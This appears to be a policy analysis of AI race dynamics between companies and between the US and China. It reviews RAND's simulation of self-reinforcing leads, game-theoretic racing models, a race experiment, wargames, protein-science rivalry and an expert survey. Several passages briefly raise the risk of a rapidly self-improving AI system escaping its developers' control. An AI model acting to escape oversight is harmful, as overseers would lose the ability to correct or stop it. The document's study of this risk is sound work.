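| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0 | 30.1 |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2 | 67.5 |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5 | 92.8 |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3 | 9.6 |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6 | 14.5 |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8 | 19.3 |

Denial works well against a lead that grows through deployment and investment, but usually fails against one that grows through AI research. The first result rests on only about 80 runs. The second partly follows from how RAND defines the policy. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, while the positive values range up to 0.50, so λx usually stays positive. A policy that disrupted the leader's research more severely might do better.

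RAND concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the runs with a positive λx, where strong denial prevents about a quarter of hundredfold gaps if it starts early enough, but only 11.5 percent if it starts at the fivefold mark. It fits the other runs less well, because strong denial prevents three times as many hundredfold gaps as weak denial even when it starts at the fivefold mark, and starting it earlier makes little difference.

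These policies resemble American export controls, but in the model the follower imposes them. If the United States leads, China would have to deny it chips. China has little control over American chip supplies unless it threatens Taiwan, so the option that works best in the simulations could be one of the most dangerous in practice.

### How much depends on one parameter

RAND draws λx uniformly between −0.30 and 0.50. Positive values, which represent AI progress that is self-reinforcing from the start, make up 62.5 percent of that range (0.50 out of 0.80). With the other ranges RAND chose, no lead can converge when λx is positive.

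About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have a positive λx, and 1,942 of them, or about 78 percent, reach a hundredfold gap. Of the remaining 1,500 or so, only 82 do, about 5 percent, and more than half converge. Someone who accepted all of RAND's other ranges would therefore expect a hundredfold gap about 13 percent of the time if they gave self-reinforcement a 10 percent chance, and about 70 percent of the time if they gave it a 90 percent chance.

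The other ranges favour divergence too. RAND acknowledges that β and ρ have no empirical precedent and lets both vary from 0 to 1, while λx and λz never fall below −0.30 and −0.36 respectively. As a result, about 86 percent of draws with a negative λx still satisfy the flywheel condition when hardware is ample. The simulation shares describe the ranges RAND chose and are not probabilities. RAND also warns against reading them as forecasts.

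The equations also become implausible when gaps are large. With λx at 0.50 and no other influence, a 10 percent lead in technology would grow to more than a millionfold within ten years. RAND notes that if followers caught up faster as they fell further behind, the gap would stop growing at some very large but finite size. With that change, some leads that grow in RAND's model would close instead.

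The model leaves out trade between the blocs, alliances and most political responses. It also assumes that AGI can replace any worker and that both blocs can deploy it reliably, so it omits much of the conversion problem CNAS describes. RAND finds that a decisive advantage remains possible when AI replaces people imperfectly, though it might take longer to achieve.

Perhaps the most important omission is alignment failure. In the model, a leader whose AI improves itself becomes extremely rich, but rapid self-improvement might be when developers lose control, in which case neither bloc would win. A high λx should make a planner more worried about a permanent lead, but also less sure that the leading country would hold it.

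### Is AI progress already self-reinforcing?

RAND bases its upper limit for λx on a 2025 Forethought paper by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. They estimate that better software has recently had the same effect as doubling a developer's compute every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year in natural logarithms. They also suggest that automating AI research could make software progress three to six times as fast.

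RAND assumes that the speed-up is fourfold, that half of software progress counts towards the technology gap, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the gain after rivals copy what they can. These assumptions give 0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4, or about 0.53, which RAND rounds down to 0.5. A threefold speed-up would give 0.35 and a sixfold one 0.88. RAND cites some evidence for the one-half figure but none for the one-quarter figure. If the leader kept only a tenth of the gain, the fourfold speed-up would give 0.21.

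The calculation also measures a different quantity from the one the model uses. It gives the speed at which the gap would widen while only the leader had automated research, which is 0.53 a year. In the model, however, λx multiplies the existing gap, so a gap twice as large widens twice as fast. The two agree only when the gap is 1, meaning the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good. RAND's upper limit understates the initial effect of automation for a smaller lead and overstates it, perhaps enormously, for a larger one. The leader's advantage from automation would also shrink once the follower automated its own research, but the model keeps λx the same for all 20 years.

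*Recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, is therefore not enough to make λx positive. AI could double the speed of research everywhere and leave the gap between countries unchanged. For the gap to widen on its own, the leader has to gain more from AI than its rivals do, and that extra gain has to grow with its lead.

A high share of automated work would not by itself show that a lead will last. Even if AI writes nearly all of a developer's code, progress might speed up only slightly if the researchers then spend most of their time waiting for chips to run experiments. And if a Chinese developer can rent the same American model to write its own code, it gets much of the same benefit.

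The record through 2025 doesn't look like strong self-reinforcement. With λx at 0.50 and no other influence, the technology gap between the United States and China would have grown to about four and a half times its original size in three years. The lag Epoch AI measured was longest in May 2024 and shows no such growth. The lead among American developers has also changed hands several times since early 2025, though one might expect a company with strong internal feedback to pull away.

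This is decent evidence that λx has not been near the top of RAND's range, but much weaker evidence that λx is negative, since copying by followers could have hidden some positive feedback. People also did most AI research during those years, so we can't infer from that record what happens when AI does most of it.

Secrecy could raise λx even if the technology improved no faster. American developers tend to hold back their best models for months, which put followers at little disadvantage when those models mainly answered customers' questions. If the models do research, the developer gets months of faster progress from models that rivals can't rent or distil, and it keeps more of the gain.

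RAND advises governments to track the strength of these feedbacks rather than wait for a capability milestone. The best evidence that they are strong would be a lead that grew as AI took over more of the research while both sides' shares of compute stayed the same. The new limits on chip rentals and distillation could widen the gap between the United States and China in 2027 even if AI contributed nothing to its own improvement, so a wider gap alone would not show that the feedbacks are strong.

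## Why can a race make every competitor less careful?

If a lead in AI might become permanent, developers have more at stake in finishing first, and each may skip precautions it would take if it had no competitors. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) treats this as a collective action problem, in which each company does what is best for itself and they all end up worse off. In game theorists' models of such races, even competitors who understand the danger and want to avoid it may skip precautions. The models give different answers about what makes a race more dangerous, mostly because a few of their assumptions differ.

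### The 2013 model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams that each want to build the first powerful AI. The rules are:

- Each team has a capability, c. Chance sets it anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
- Precautions cost speed, so a team's score is c − s. The highest score wins.
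- The winner's AI works with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 after a disaster, whoever causes it.

The number e is the *enmity* between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A company that would go bankrupt if it came second might have a high e even if its managers liked their competitors.

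The maximum μ measures how much ability matters compared with recklessness. If μ is 0.5, the least able team can beat any fully careful team by dropping its own precautions. If μ is 3, one team may be so far ahead that nobody can overtake it.

A team with no rivals gains nothing from speed, so it would choose total safety. Any lower level therefore counts as cutting corners. To predict what rivals choose, Armstrong and colleagues look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. Teams might reach it gradually, each trimming its precautions a little because the others have trimmed theirs.

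### How much safety a lead can buy

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s and wins, the follower expects (1 − e)s. To overtake, the follower has to choose a safety level at least slightly below s − D. It would then win, and its AI would work with a probability of almost s − D. Overtaking is worthwhile if:

s − D > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e

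The leader can therefore keep its safety as high as D/e, up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

For example, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of at most 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. The follower expects a payoff of 0.2 if it lets the leader win and slightly less if it overtakes, so it doesn't overtake. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.5, the follower would expect 0.25 from losing and almost 0.3 from overtaking. It would overtake with a safety level below 0.3, so the leader's attempt to be more careful would make a disaster more likely.

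The table shows the leader's safety level for other leads and enmities.

| Lead, D | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Doubling the lead has the same effect as halving the enmity. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader can put more than its lead into safety, because the follower also fears a disaster and keeps some precautions. At an enmity of 1, a disaster is no worse for the follower than losing the race, so it drops all its precautions and the leader can put only its lead into safety.

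We can convert this to months by assuming that total safety would take 24 months of extra work. A six-month lead is then a D of 0.25, which allows a safety level of 0.5 if enmity is 0.5. A 16-day lead, like Google's over OpenAI in 2025, is a D of about 0.02 and allows a safety level of only 0.04 with the same enmity. An American developer may mind losing to another American company less than losing to a Chinese one, but with a 16-day lead, enmity between the American companies would have to be about 0.04 to make them as careful as a six-month lead over China would.

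### More enmity, more teams, more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average chance of disaster over all the capabilities that chance might assign. They do this for three cases.

In the **no-information** case, teams don't know even their own capability. This is plausible because a laboratory may know what staff and money it has without knowing how hard AI is to build. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Replacing a rival's win with its own is worth s × e to the team, where e is enmity. But the cut also makes the team's own AI more dangerous, which matters only if the team wins, and with n teams its chance of winning is 1/n. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), so safety falls as enmity or the number of teams rises.

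When capabilities are private information, each team knows only its own capability, x, and chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1. Strong teams are careful because they will probably win anyway, while weak teams give up safety for a better chance of winning.

**Public information.** Everyone knows everything, and the leader's safety is D/e, where D is the gap between the top two teams.

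Their formulas give these chances of disaster, in percent:

| μ | Teams | Enmity | No information | Private | Public |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 56 | 42 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50 | 67 | 67 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 60 | 72 | 67 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 80 | 83 | 83 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 15 | 30 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 17 | 33 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 40 | 50 | 54 |

More enmity never makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, because the top two are likely to be closer together. When μ is 1, the average gap between them is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. The exception is a race with private information in which ability matters a lot. If μ is 4 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

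Information can hurt because teams can use it to judge when cutting corners would work. A team that knows nothing about its position must assume that skipping a precaution probably won't change who wins, but two teams that learn they are almost level know that skipping one might. Competitors in a race respond to what they learn about the lead, whereas in the earlier example of strategies A and B, measuring the lead didn't change it, so better information could only help the planner.

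The abstract of *Racing to the Precipice* says that danger increases the more teams know about each other, which is too strong. In the model, it is always at least as safe for teams to know no one's capabilities, including their own. But once teams know their own capabilities, learning their rivals' capabilities can reduce the danger. With two teams, a μ of 1 and an enmity of 0.5, it cuts the risk from 56 to 42 percent, because some teams discover that they have room to be careful. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this in the body of the paper.

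### When the better team can lose

In the 2013 model, even a tiny advantage in score guarantees victory. Real research involves luck, so Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give the team with the lower score some chance of winning. They use *decisiveness*, or m, to describe how much small advantages matter. A team whose score is higher by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−m·d)). With a 0.2 advantage, the higher-scoring team wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1, 77 percent if m is 6 and more than 99 percent if m is 30. As m becomes very large, the results match those of the 2013 model.

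A less decisive race is generally safer, since giving up a precaution improves a team's chance of winning only slightly. Decisiveness, m, also affects whether public information is more dangerous than private information. In an example with a μ of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, it is more dangerous only if m is above about 6. In a less decisive race, the extra care of teams that learn they are far apart outweighs the extra haste of those that learn they are close. Published estimates of the lead could therefore make a race safer while nobody is sure how to build AGI, and more dangerous once the method is clear.

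Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Cold War to illustrate the effects of information. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile programme, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States hurried to build missiles. By 1961 it had 40 and knew that the Soviet Union had only four. Yet it kept building, and had more than 1,000 by 1965. Fear of being behind may explain the hurried start, but it can't explain most of the build-up.

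The analysis also covers the case where the losing team's tests can cause a disaster. This seems realistic for AI, since companies that come second still train and release models. Each team then gets only part of the benefit of its own care, so it takes less care. If both teams' precautions count equally and enmity is 0.9, teams without information choose 55 percent of the safety they would choose if only the winner's precautions mattered, unless that level was already at the maximum.

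### When the laggard gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), gives a case where a large gap isn't good for safety, unlike in the cases so far. In its model, two states learn about a technology over time. At each step, a state can wait until it understands the technology better, deploy a weaker version that it understands fairly well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build.

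If enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is poor, the laggard waits, and the danger grows if it catches up, much as in the 2013 model. But if enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it deploys a risky version while still behind, and the danger falls if it catches up. The 2013 model has no such gambles because a distant follower can't win. In this model, a gamble has some chance of success because the leader may still be waiting or its attempt may fail. Fernández Domingos and Han have since tested whether people gamble this way when they are behind, in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

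The two models have conflicting implications for an American government that wants a larger lead over China. A larger lead gives American developers more time for safety, but it could also make China more willing to take risks. That greater willingness depends on China believing both that it would lose a great deal by coming second and that its weaker technology might still win.

Safety research can also backfire in this model. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, the states can settle on using only weaker versions of the technology if each use of the most powerful version has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing disaster. If that chance is below about 17 percent, they always use the most powerful version. An improvement that cut the danger from 21 to 16 percent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Economists call this *risk compensation*, as when a driver goes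 faster because the car has better brakes. It is less of a problem between bitter enemies, who are more likely to be using the most powerful version already. Once a technology is safe enough, further safety improvements reduce the overall risk.

### The price of compute and the cost of safety

Governments and donors can change how much compute developers can afford, but the effect on safety isn't obvious. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) considers developers who use compute for both performance and safety. When the developers are alike, a higher compute price makes them safer only if extra compute raises performance faster than it raises safety. If doubling a developer's compute doubled its performance but only slightly improved its safety, a higher price would mainly slow the race. If safety work needed the compute more, because researchers had to run a huge number of tests, a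 higher price could reduce safety.

The effect of a subsidy on safety depends on which developer gets it. Under the D/e formula, with an enmity of 0.5, a subsidy to the follower that cuts the lead from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.2. A subsidy to the leader that raised the lead to 0.3 would let it increase its safety to 0.6. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* likewise finds that it is often better to subsidise the more productive developer, and that a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make the chance of disaster as low as one likes.

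It is usually good to subsidise a developer that takes safety *much* more seriously than its competitors, which in the paper means believing that safety is much harder to achieve. But subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious often reduces safety. A donor who wants to fund the most careful AI company therefore needs to know how much more careful it is, and whether her money would put it further ahead or bring it level with a less careful rival.

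The performance developers lose by taking precautions may matter more than the price of compute. In the 2013 model, each unit of safety lowers a developer's score by one unit. If it lowers the score by k units instead, a follower trailing by D has to cut its safety to D/k below the leader's to overtake, so the leader can keep a safety level of D/(k·e), where e is enmity. If k is a half, a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 allow a safety level of 0.8 rather than 0.4. Research that lowers k therefore helps as much as a longer lead, as long as developers don't respond by taking on more dangerous work.

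### Why join a race that is a bad bet?

In the 2013 model, every team takes part. A company may stay in the race even if it thinks AGI is too dangerous. Suppose two companies are racing. The winner gains 100 if its AI works, the loser gains nothing, and a disaster costs each of them 1,000. If the chance of disaster is 20 percent, even a company certain to win would expect a net loss of 120 (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120).

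But if one company quits, the other will build AGI anyway, and the company that quit still expects −200. If it stays and has an even chance of winning, it expects −200 + 40 = −160. So it stays, even though it would prefer that nobody built AGI.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that firms behave this way when there are more than a critical number of them. Below that number, AGI has a positive expected value for the firms. The University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, suggests that this helps explain why some company leaders warn about AI while investing heavily in it. These leaders may sincerely want rules that apply to everyone, though a leader who only wanted to look responsible might say the same thing.

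In the example, the 200 appears whether the company stays or quits, so it cancels out. The company would stay even if the loss from a disaster were a million. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly concludes that the size of a catastrophe doesn't make competitors delay deploying AGI, because everyone would bear it.

The cancellation works only if a company can't change the danger. Suppose the remaining company would hurry less without a rival, so that quitting cut the chance of disaster to 15 percent. Quitting would then have an expected value of −150, which is better than the −160 from staying in the race. The size of the disaster also matters in the 2013 model, where teams choose how careful to be. In that model, enmity is the loss from coming second divided by the loss from a disaster, both compared with winning safely. In the example it is 100/1,100, or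 0.09, and a lead of 0.2 is enough for total safety. If the value of a disaster were only −100, enmity would be 100/200, or 0.5, and safety would drop to 0.4 with the same lead. The prospect of a worse disaster therefore makes a company more careful only if it believes it can affect the danger.

### Are fewer companies safer?

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms increases both the total speed of development and the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, the extra resources can also make AGI safer, because a firm can spend more on safety without falling behind. When there are many, they can make it less safe. Dziuda therefore favours limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. In the model, a cautious public AI project could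 also lead private firms to be more careful, even though it adds a competitor.

By contrast, in the earlier model from *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), adding competitors beyond the second makes everyone less reckless. All the competitors die if their activity crosses an unknown threshold, and having at least two of them creates the danger. They all end up equally reckless, even if they value the prize differently, and only the competitor most willing to take risks determines which levels of activity are stable. If so, persuading most companies to care more about safety may achieve little while the company most willing to take risks stays the same.

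The effect of the number of competitors is less certain than the 2013 model suggests, and it may be smaller in practice. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) finds that only the most competitive teams enter a race that costs a lot and rewards a single winner. Small developers have little reason to compete for AGI if a serious attempt costs hundreds of billions of dollars. Merging two small companies would then do little for safety, while merging the leader with its closest rival might do a lot.

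### Which assumptions make the race so dangerous?

The pessimistic result depends on the assumptions that there is only one winner, that safety work slows competitors down, and that everyone shares the harm. Each assumption is only partly true of AI.

Anthropic and OpenAI both earn billions of dollars, so coming second in today's AI competition is still valuable, and enmity in the model's sense may be low. It would rise if companies expected the first to reach AGI to take the whole market. Rivals could prevent this by agreeing in advance to share the gains. Under a *windfall clause*, developers promise to donate much of any enormous profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* finds that firms benefit from joining in a wide range of cases, and join more often when the competition is more dangerous. If such a promise cut enmity from 0.5 to 0.25, a leader with a lead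 of 0.2 could raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.8. A leading state could also share some of its discoveries in return for a laggard's promise not to pursue a dangerous technology. *The IAEA Solution* finds that such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing.

Safety can also help a company compete. Businesses don't want an AI that deletes their files, so a developer that prevents this may sell more and have more money for research. In the model, k would be zero or negative for such work, and every team would do all of it. But customers can't easily judge whether a developer protects its AI models from theft, or whether a future one might escape its control. Competition could make AI products safer in the ways customers notice while developers neglect other precautions. Finding out which precautions they actually neglect requires evidence about their conduct, which models of competition don't provide.

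A company that can learn from its competitors' mistakes has a reason to let them deploy first, and may even wait longer than is good for it. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can cause either such a delay or a race to the bottom. The race is more likely when companies use similar technology.

Finally, some harms fall mainly on whoever causes them. A company whose chatbot gives dangerous medical advice may face lawsuits while its rivals gain customers. Suppose the follower in the 2013 model is as well off after the leader's disaster as after the leader's success. With an enmity of 0.5, the follower's expected payoff is 0.5 if the leader wins, however careless the leader is. If the lead is 0.2 and the leader's safety level is s, overtaking is worthwhile only if s − 0.2 is more than 0.5, so the leader can keep a safety level of 0.7 instead of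 0.4. Liability law can shift some of the harm onto careless developers, but no court could make a company pay for a disaster that destroyed civilisation.

The length of the race also matters, and its effect depends on who is harmed by carelessness. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) distinguish personal from collective risks, and ask both when safe behaviour is best for everyone and when it spreads among competitors who copy whoever does well. An invented example shows why the two answers may differ. Suppose a race takes six rounds of safe work or four rounds of careless work, and each careless round has a 2 percent chance of knocking the company out. Against a safe rival, a careless company wins 92 percent of the time and a safe one wins half the time. In a race ten times as long, a careless company has a 45 percent chance of surviving to the end, so safe work is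 the better choice whatever the rival does.

If a careless company's accident ruins both companies, carelessness is still the better strategy in the short race, but the long race has two stable outcomes: both companies are careful, or both are careless. In the long race, a company facing a careful rival wins 50 percent of the time if it is careful and 45 percent if it is careless. A company facing a careless rival never wins by being careful, because the rival either finishes first or ruins them both, but it wins about 10 percent of the time by being careless too. The long race isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because carelessness lowers a company's chance of winning against a careful rival. A 2026 essay, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, objects to applying that label to AI and lets readers enter their own estimates of the danger. Each company in the long race wants to be careful if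 it expects the other to be, so a promise that both believe could be enough to keep them safe.

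## Do people take more risks when a rival is ahead?

Race models predict how calculating competitors would act, but real people may be more cautious or more reckless. Having a rival at all might make them cut corners, and being behind might make them less careful than being ahead. If so, a larger American lead could push China to gamble, as in the model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe.

### A race between two imaginary companies

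Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and asked them to imagine running a company in a technology race. Each participant played against one other. In every round, both chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choice, progress, earnings and risk. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

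Whoever had gone further at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. Unsafe choices also earned one or two more points per round than Safe ones. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race, a risk losers didn't face. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. In the 60 percent group, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30 percent chance of a setback.

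Under these rules, a player can gain by taking a small risk. If two people always choose Safe in a nine-round race, each gets 59 points. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins outright. Even in the 90 percent group, the player's risk of a setback would be only 10 percent, and they could expect about 99 points.

The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. On average they chose Unsafe 58 percent of the time.

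Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, recording them publicly before collecting the data. They expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected people's choice among six gambles, a measure of their general appetite for risk, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. Both predictions failed. People chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time in both groups, which in the 90 percent group meant roughly an even chance of losing everything if they won. The 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, so people did respond somewhat to a very low risk.

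The strongest positive result is that people were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had. For a player who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe (coefficient 0.607). A 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe move by the rival would become about 65 percent after an Unsafe move.

This may overstate how much people react to each other. Two players who both settle into Unsafe play early on will keep following each other's Unsafe choices with more of their own, even if neither is responding to the last round. In the preregistered form of the analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the odds are only about 1.3 times as high. That result just misses the usual standard of statistical significance, a p-value below 0.05. (The p-value is the chance of a result at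 least this strong if there were no real effect.)

### Did falling behind matter?

The evidence about race position is weaker still. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for this effect only after their predictions had failed. After a round in which both players chose Safe, players who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often, but this result depends on whether the analysis accounts for each player's first choice (p = 0.048 if it does, 0.113 if it doesn't).

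The pattern is different after other rounds. The first of these analyses implies the following changes in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each extra step a player was ahead.

| Choices in the previous round | Change in odds per step ahead |
|---|---:|
| Both Safe | −26% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −7% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +19% |
| Both Unsafe | +23% |

Players who had just chosen Unsafe were more likely to choose it again if they were ahead, the opposite of what we would expect if fear of falling behind drove their choices. In a simpler analysis that combines all four cases, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, but the difference was not significant. The paper's title claims that falling behind drives unsafe development, but the results don't support a claim that strong.

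The results neither confirm nor refute the idea that people take more risks when a rival is ahead. A player could only get ahead by choosing Unsafe more often than the rival, so the players in front were often those more inclined to take risks. This could hide a real tendency to gamble when behind. Giving randomly chosen players a head start would separate the two effects. Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier contest experiments in which people often took greater risks when they had little chance of winning, although the results varied with the details of the contest.

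Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether competition itself made anyone less careful. Also, the setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk, while in most of the race models a disaster hurts everyone.

### Role-playing the race to powerful AI

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to build radically transformative AI. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and technology companies from both countries. They choose actions simultaneously and can keep some secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice.

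Between 2020 and 2024, the players included staff of AI companies, insurers and think tanks, as well as many students. Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to know about AI risk and worry about it. In at least ten games, most of the players worked in AI development or governance.

In the games, companies almost always began to race when research was public. Their players spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, but those close to the most advanced AI often ignored safety until the end. In almost all the games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy this AI the option to delay. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns, even though many players knew about the dangers before the game.

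In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing first, for example by hacking its research. The 2013 race model leaves out such attacks. Agreements to slow down were rare, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity secretly broke them.

Role-play is weak evidence of what real companies and governments would do. Players come to no harm if their imaginary AI kills everyone, but a team that delays near the end may lose the game. The designers also built some of the results into the rules, such as having companies outpace governments unless the governments acted early. The findings come from the recollections of three facilitators, who helped design the game, decided the outcomes of players' actions and co-wrote the paper. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, and they give no counts for most of the patterns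 they report.

Intelligence Rising may be more useful for suggesting possibilities. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), an earlier paper by the game's designers, notes that armies have used wargames to teach strategy since the late 18th century. After playing, a planner who had only considered whether a lagging competitor would skip safety tests might also ask whether it would attack.

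### Biologists racing to publish

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) provides better evidence that rivalry makes people less careful. It studies scientists who work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins. The scientists deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores each structure on objective measures such as the finest detail the experiment could detect. Whoever publishes first gets most of the credit, so a scientist with an unfinished structure has to choose between improving it and publishing before someone else does.

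Hill and Stein estimated the competition for each project by predicting how often other papers would cite its result, since they expected the most promising projects to attract the most competition. They based these predictions on facts available before a project began, such as the type of protein and the organism it came from. They couldn't count each scientist's rivals directly because the archive includes only the competitors who finished.

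The main comparison is between promising structures, at the 90th percentile of predicted citations, and unpromising ones, at the 10th. Promising structures were about 60 percent more likely to be in a race with another team, though only about one in ten of them was. Scientists finished the promising structures about two and a half months sooner, but the quality of these structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell curve, the average promising structure was worse than roughly three-quarters of the unpromising ones.

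Promising proteins might simply be harder to work on, but three checks suggest that this isn't the main explanation:

- Adjusting for the size and complexity of the protein reduces the difference in quality by only about a tenth.
- The same scientist did worse work on promising projects than on unpromising ones, by about half a standard deviation. The results therefore don't depend on careless scientists choosing popular topics.
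- Some government-funded groups had the job of mapping as many kinds of protein as possible, and published papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other scientists. The quality of their work fell less as projects became more promising, and they seem to have spent slightly longer on the promising ones.

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment in several fields of science that randomly varied how much competition researchers expected. Those who expected more competition said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. Randomly assigning rivals to real projects would give better evidence than any of this, but the case that competition lowered quality is still strong.

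This is weak evidence about the effect of being behind. These scientists usually can't see their rivals' progress, so they are responding to the possibility of being beaten. They may also exaggerate the danger. Hill and Stein's *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025) estimates how much being beaten hurts scientists. According to iSchools, a consortium of university information schools, projects that came second were nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in a top journal, but the 877 structural biologists in a survey significantly overestimated both their chance of losing and how much it would hurt them. If AI developers make the same mistake, they will cut more corners than the actual competition would justify.

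Careless work on proteins is expensive but rarely disastrous. Other teams later recovered most of the lost quality by repeating experiments, and Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. An AI developer could also correct some mistakes afterwards, but it could not undo the theft of a model or the escape of a system from its control.

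### What 272 experts think

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. "Competitive dynamics" scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity over the next five years, which put it at the top of the list, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks.

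On average, experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave competitive dynamics a 16.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies took no new precautions, and about a 7 percent chance if they took practical and affordable ones. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to something like democracy. The reduction was one of the largest for any of the 24 risks, which may mean that experts think races are relatively easy to make safer. But the survey didn't specify the precautions, so each expert may have imagined different ones.

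These figures are opinions, and they are probably more pessimistic than the opinions of AI experts in general. Saeri and colleagues surveyed specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and asked them to rate only the risks they knew about. They also defined competitive dynamics as a race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems, so the experts were judging how much harm such a race would do. Their answers can't be evidence that races make developers less careful. The survey also isn't entirely separate from the other research, since Saeri co-wrote the paper on Intelligence Rising and Han is one of the survey's many authors.

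### From volunteers and biologists to companies and states

The result most likely to apply to AI companies is that people rush their work when they fear someone will beat them. Like biologists, AI developers gain from being first and can't see most of their rivals' unfinished work. Biologists cut corners even though the archive publicly scores their work. Nobody publishes a comparable score for how well an AI company guards against theft or loss of control, so AI companies may be more tempted to neglect these precautions. But a company's lawyers or safety staff may object to a rushed release. Fear of being beaten probably makes AI developers rush too, but there is no reason to expect the effect to be the same size.

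If companies copy each other's recklessness, as the players in the experiment seemed to, they might also copy each other's caution. However, the players saw every choice their rival made, while a company sees when a competitor releases a model but often can't tell which tests it skipped. A company that delays a model for safety reasons is more likely to influence its rivals if it announces the delay and lets outsiders confirm the reason.

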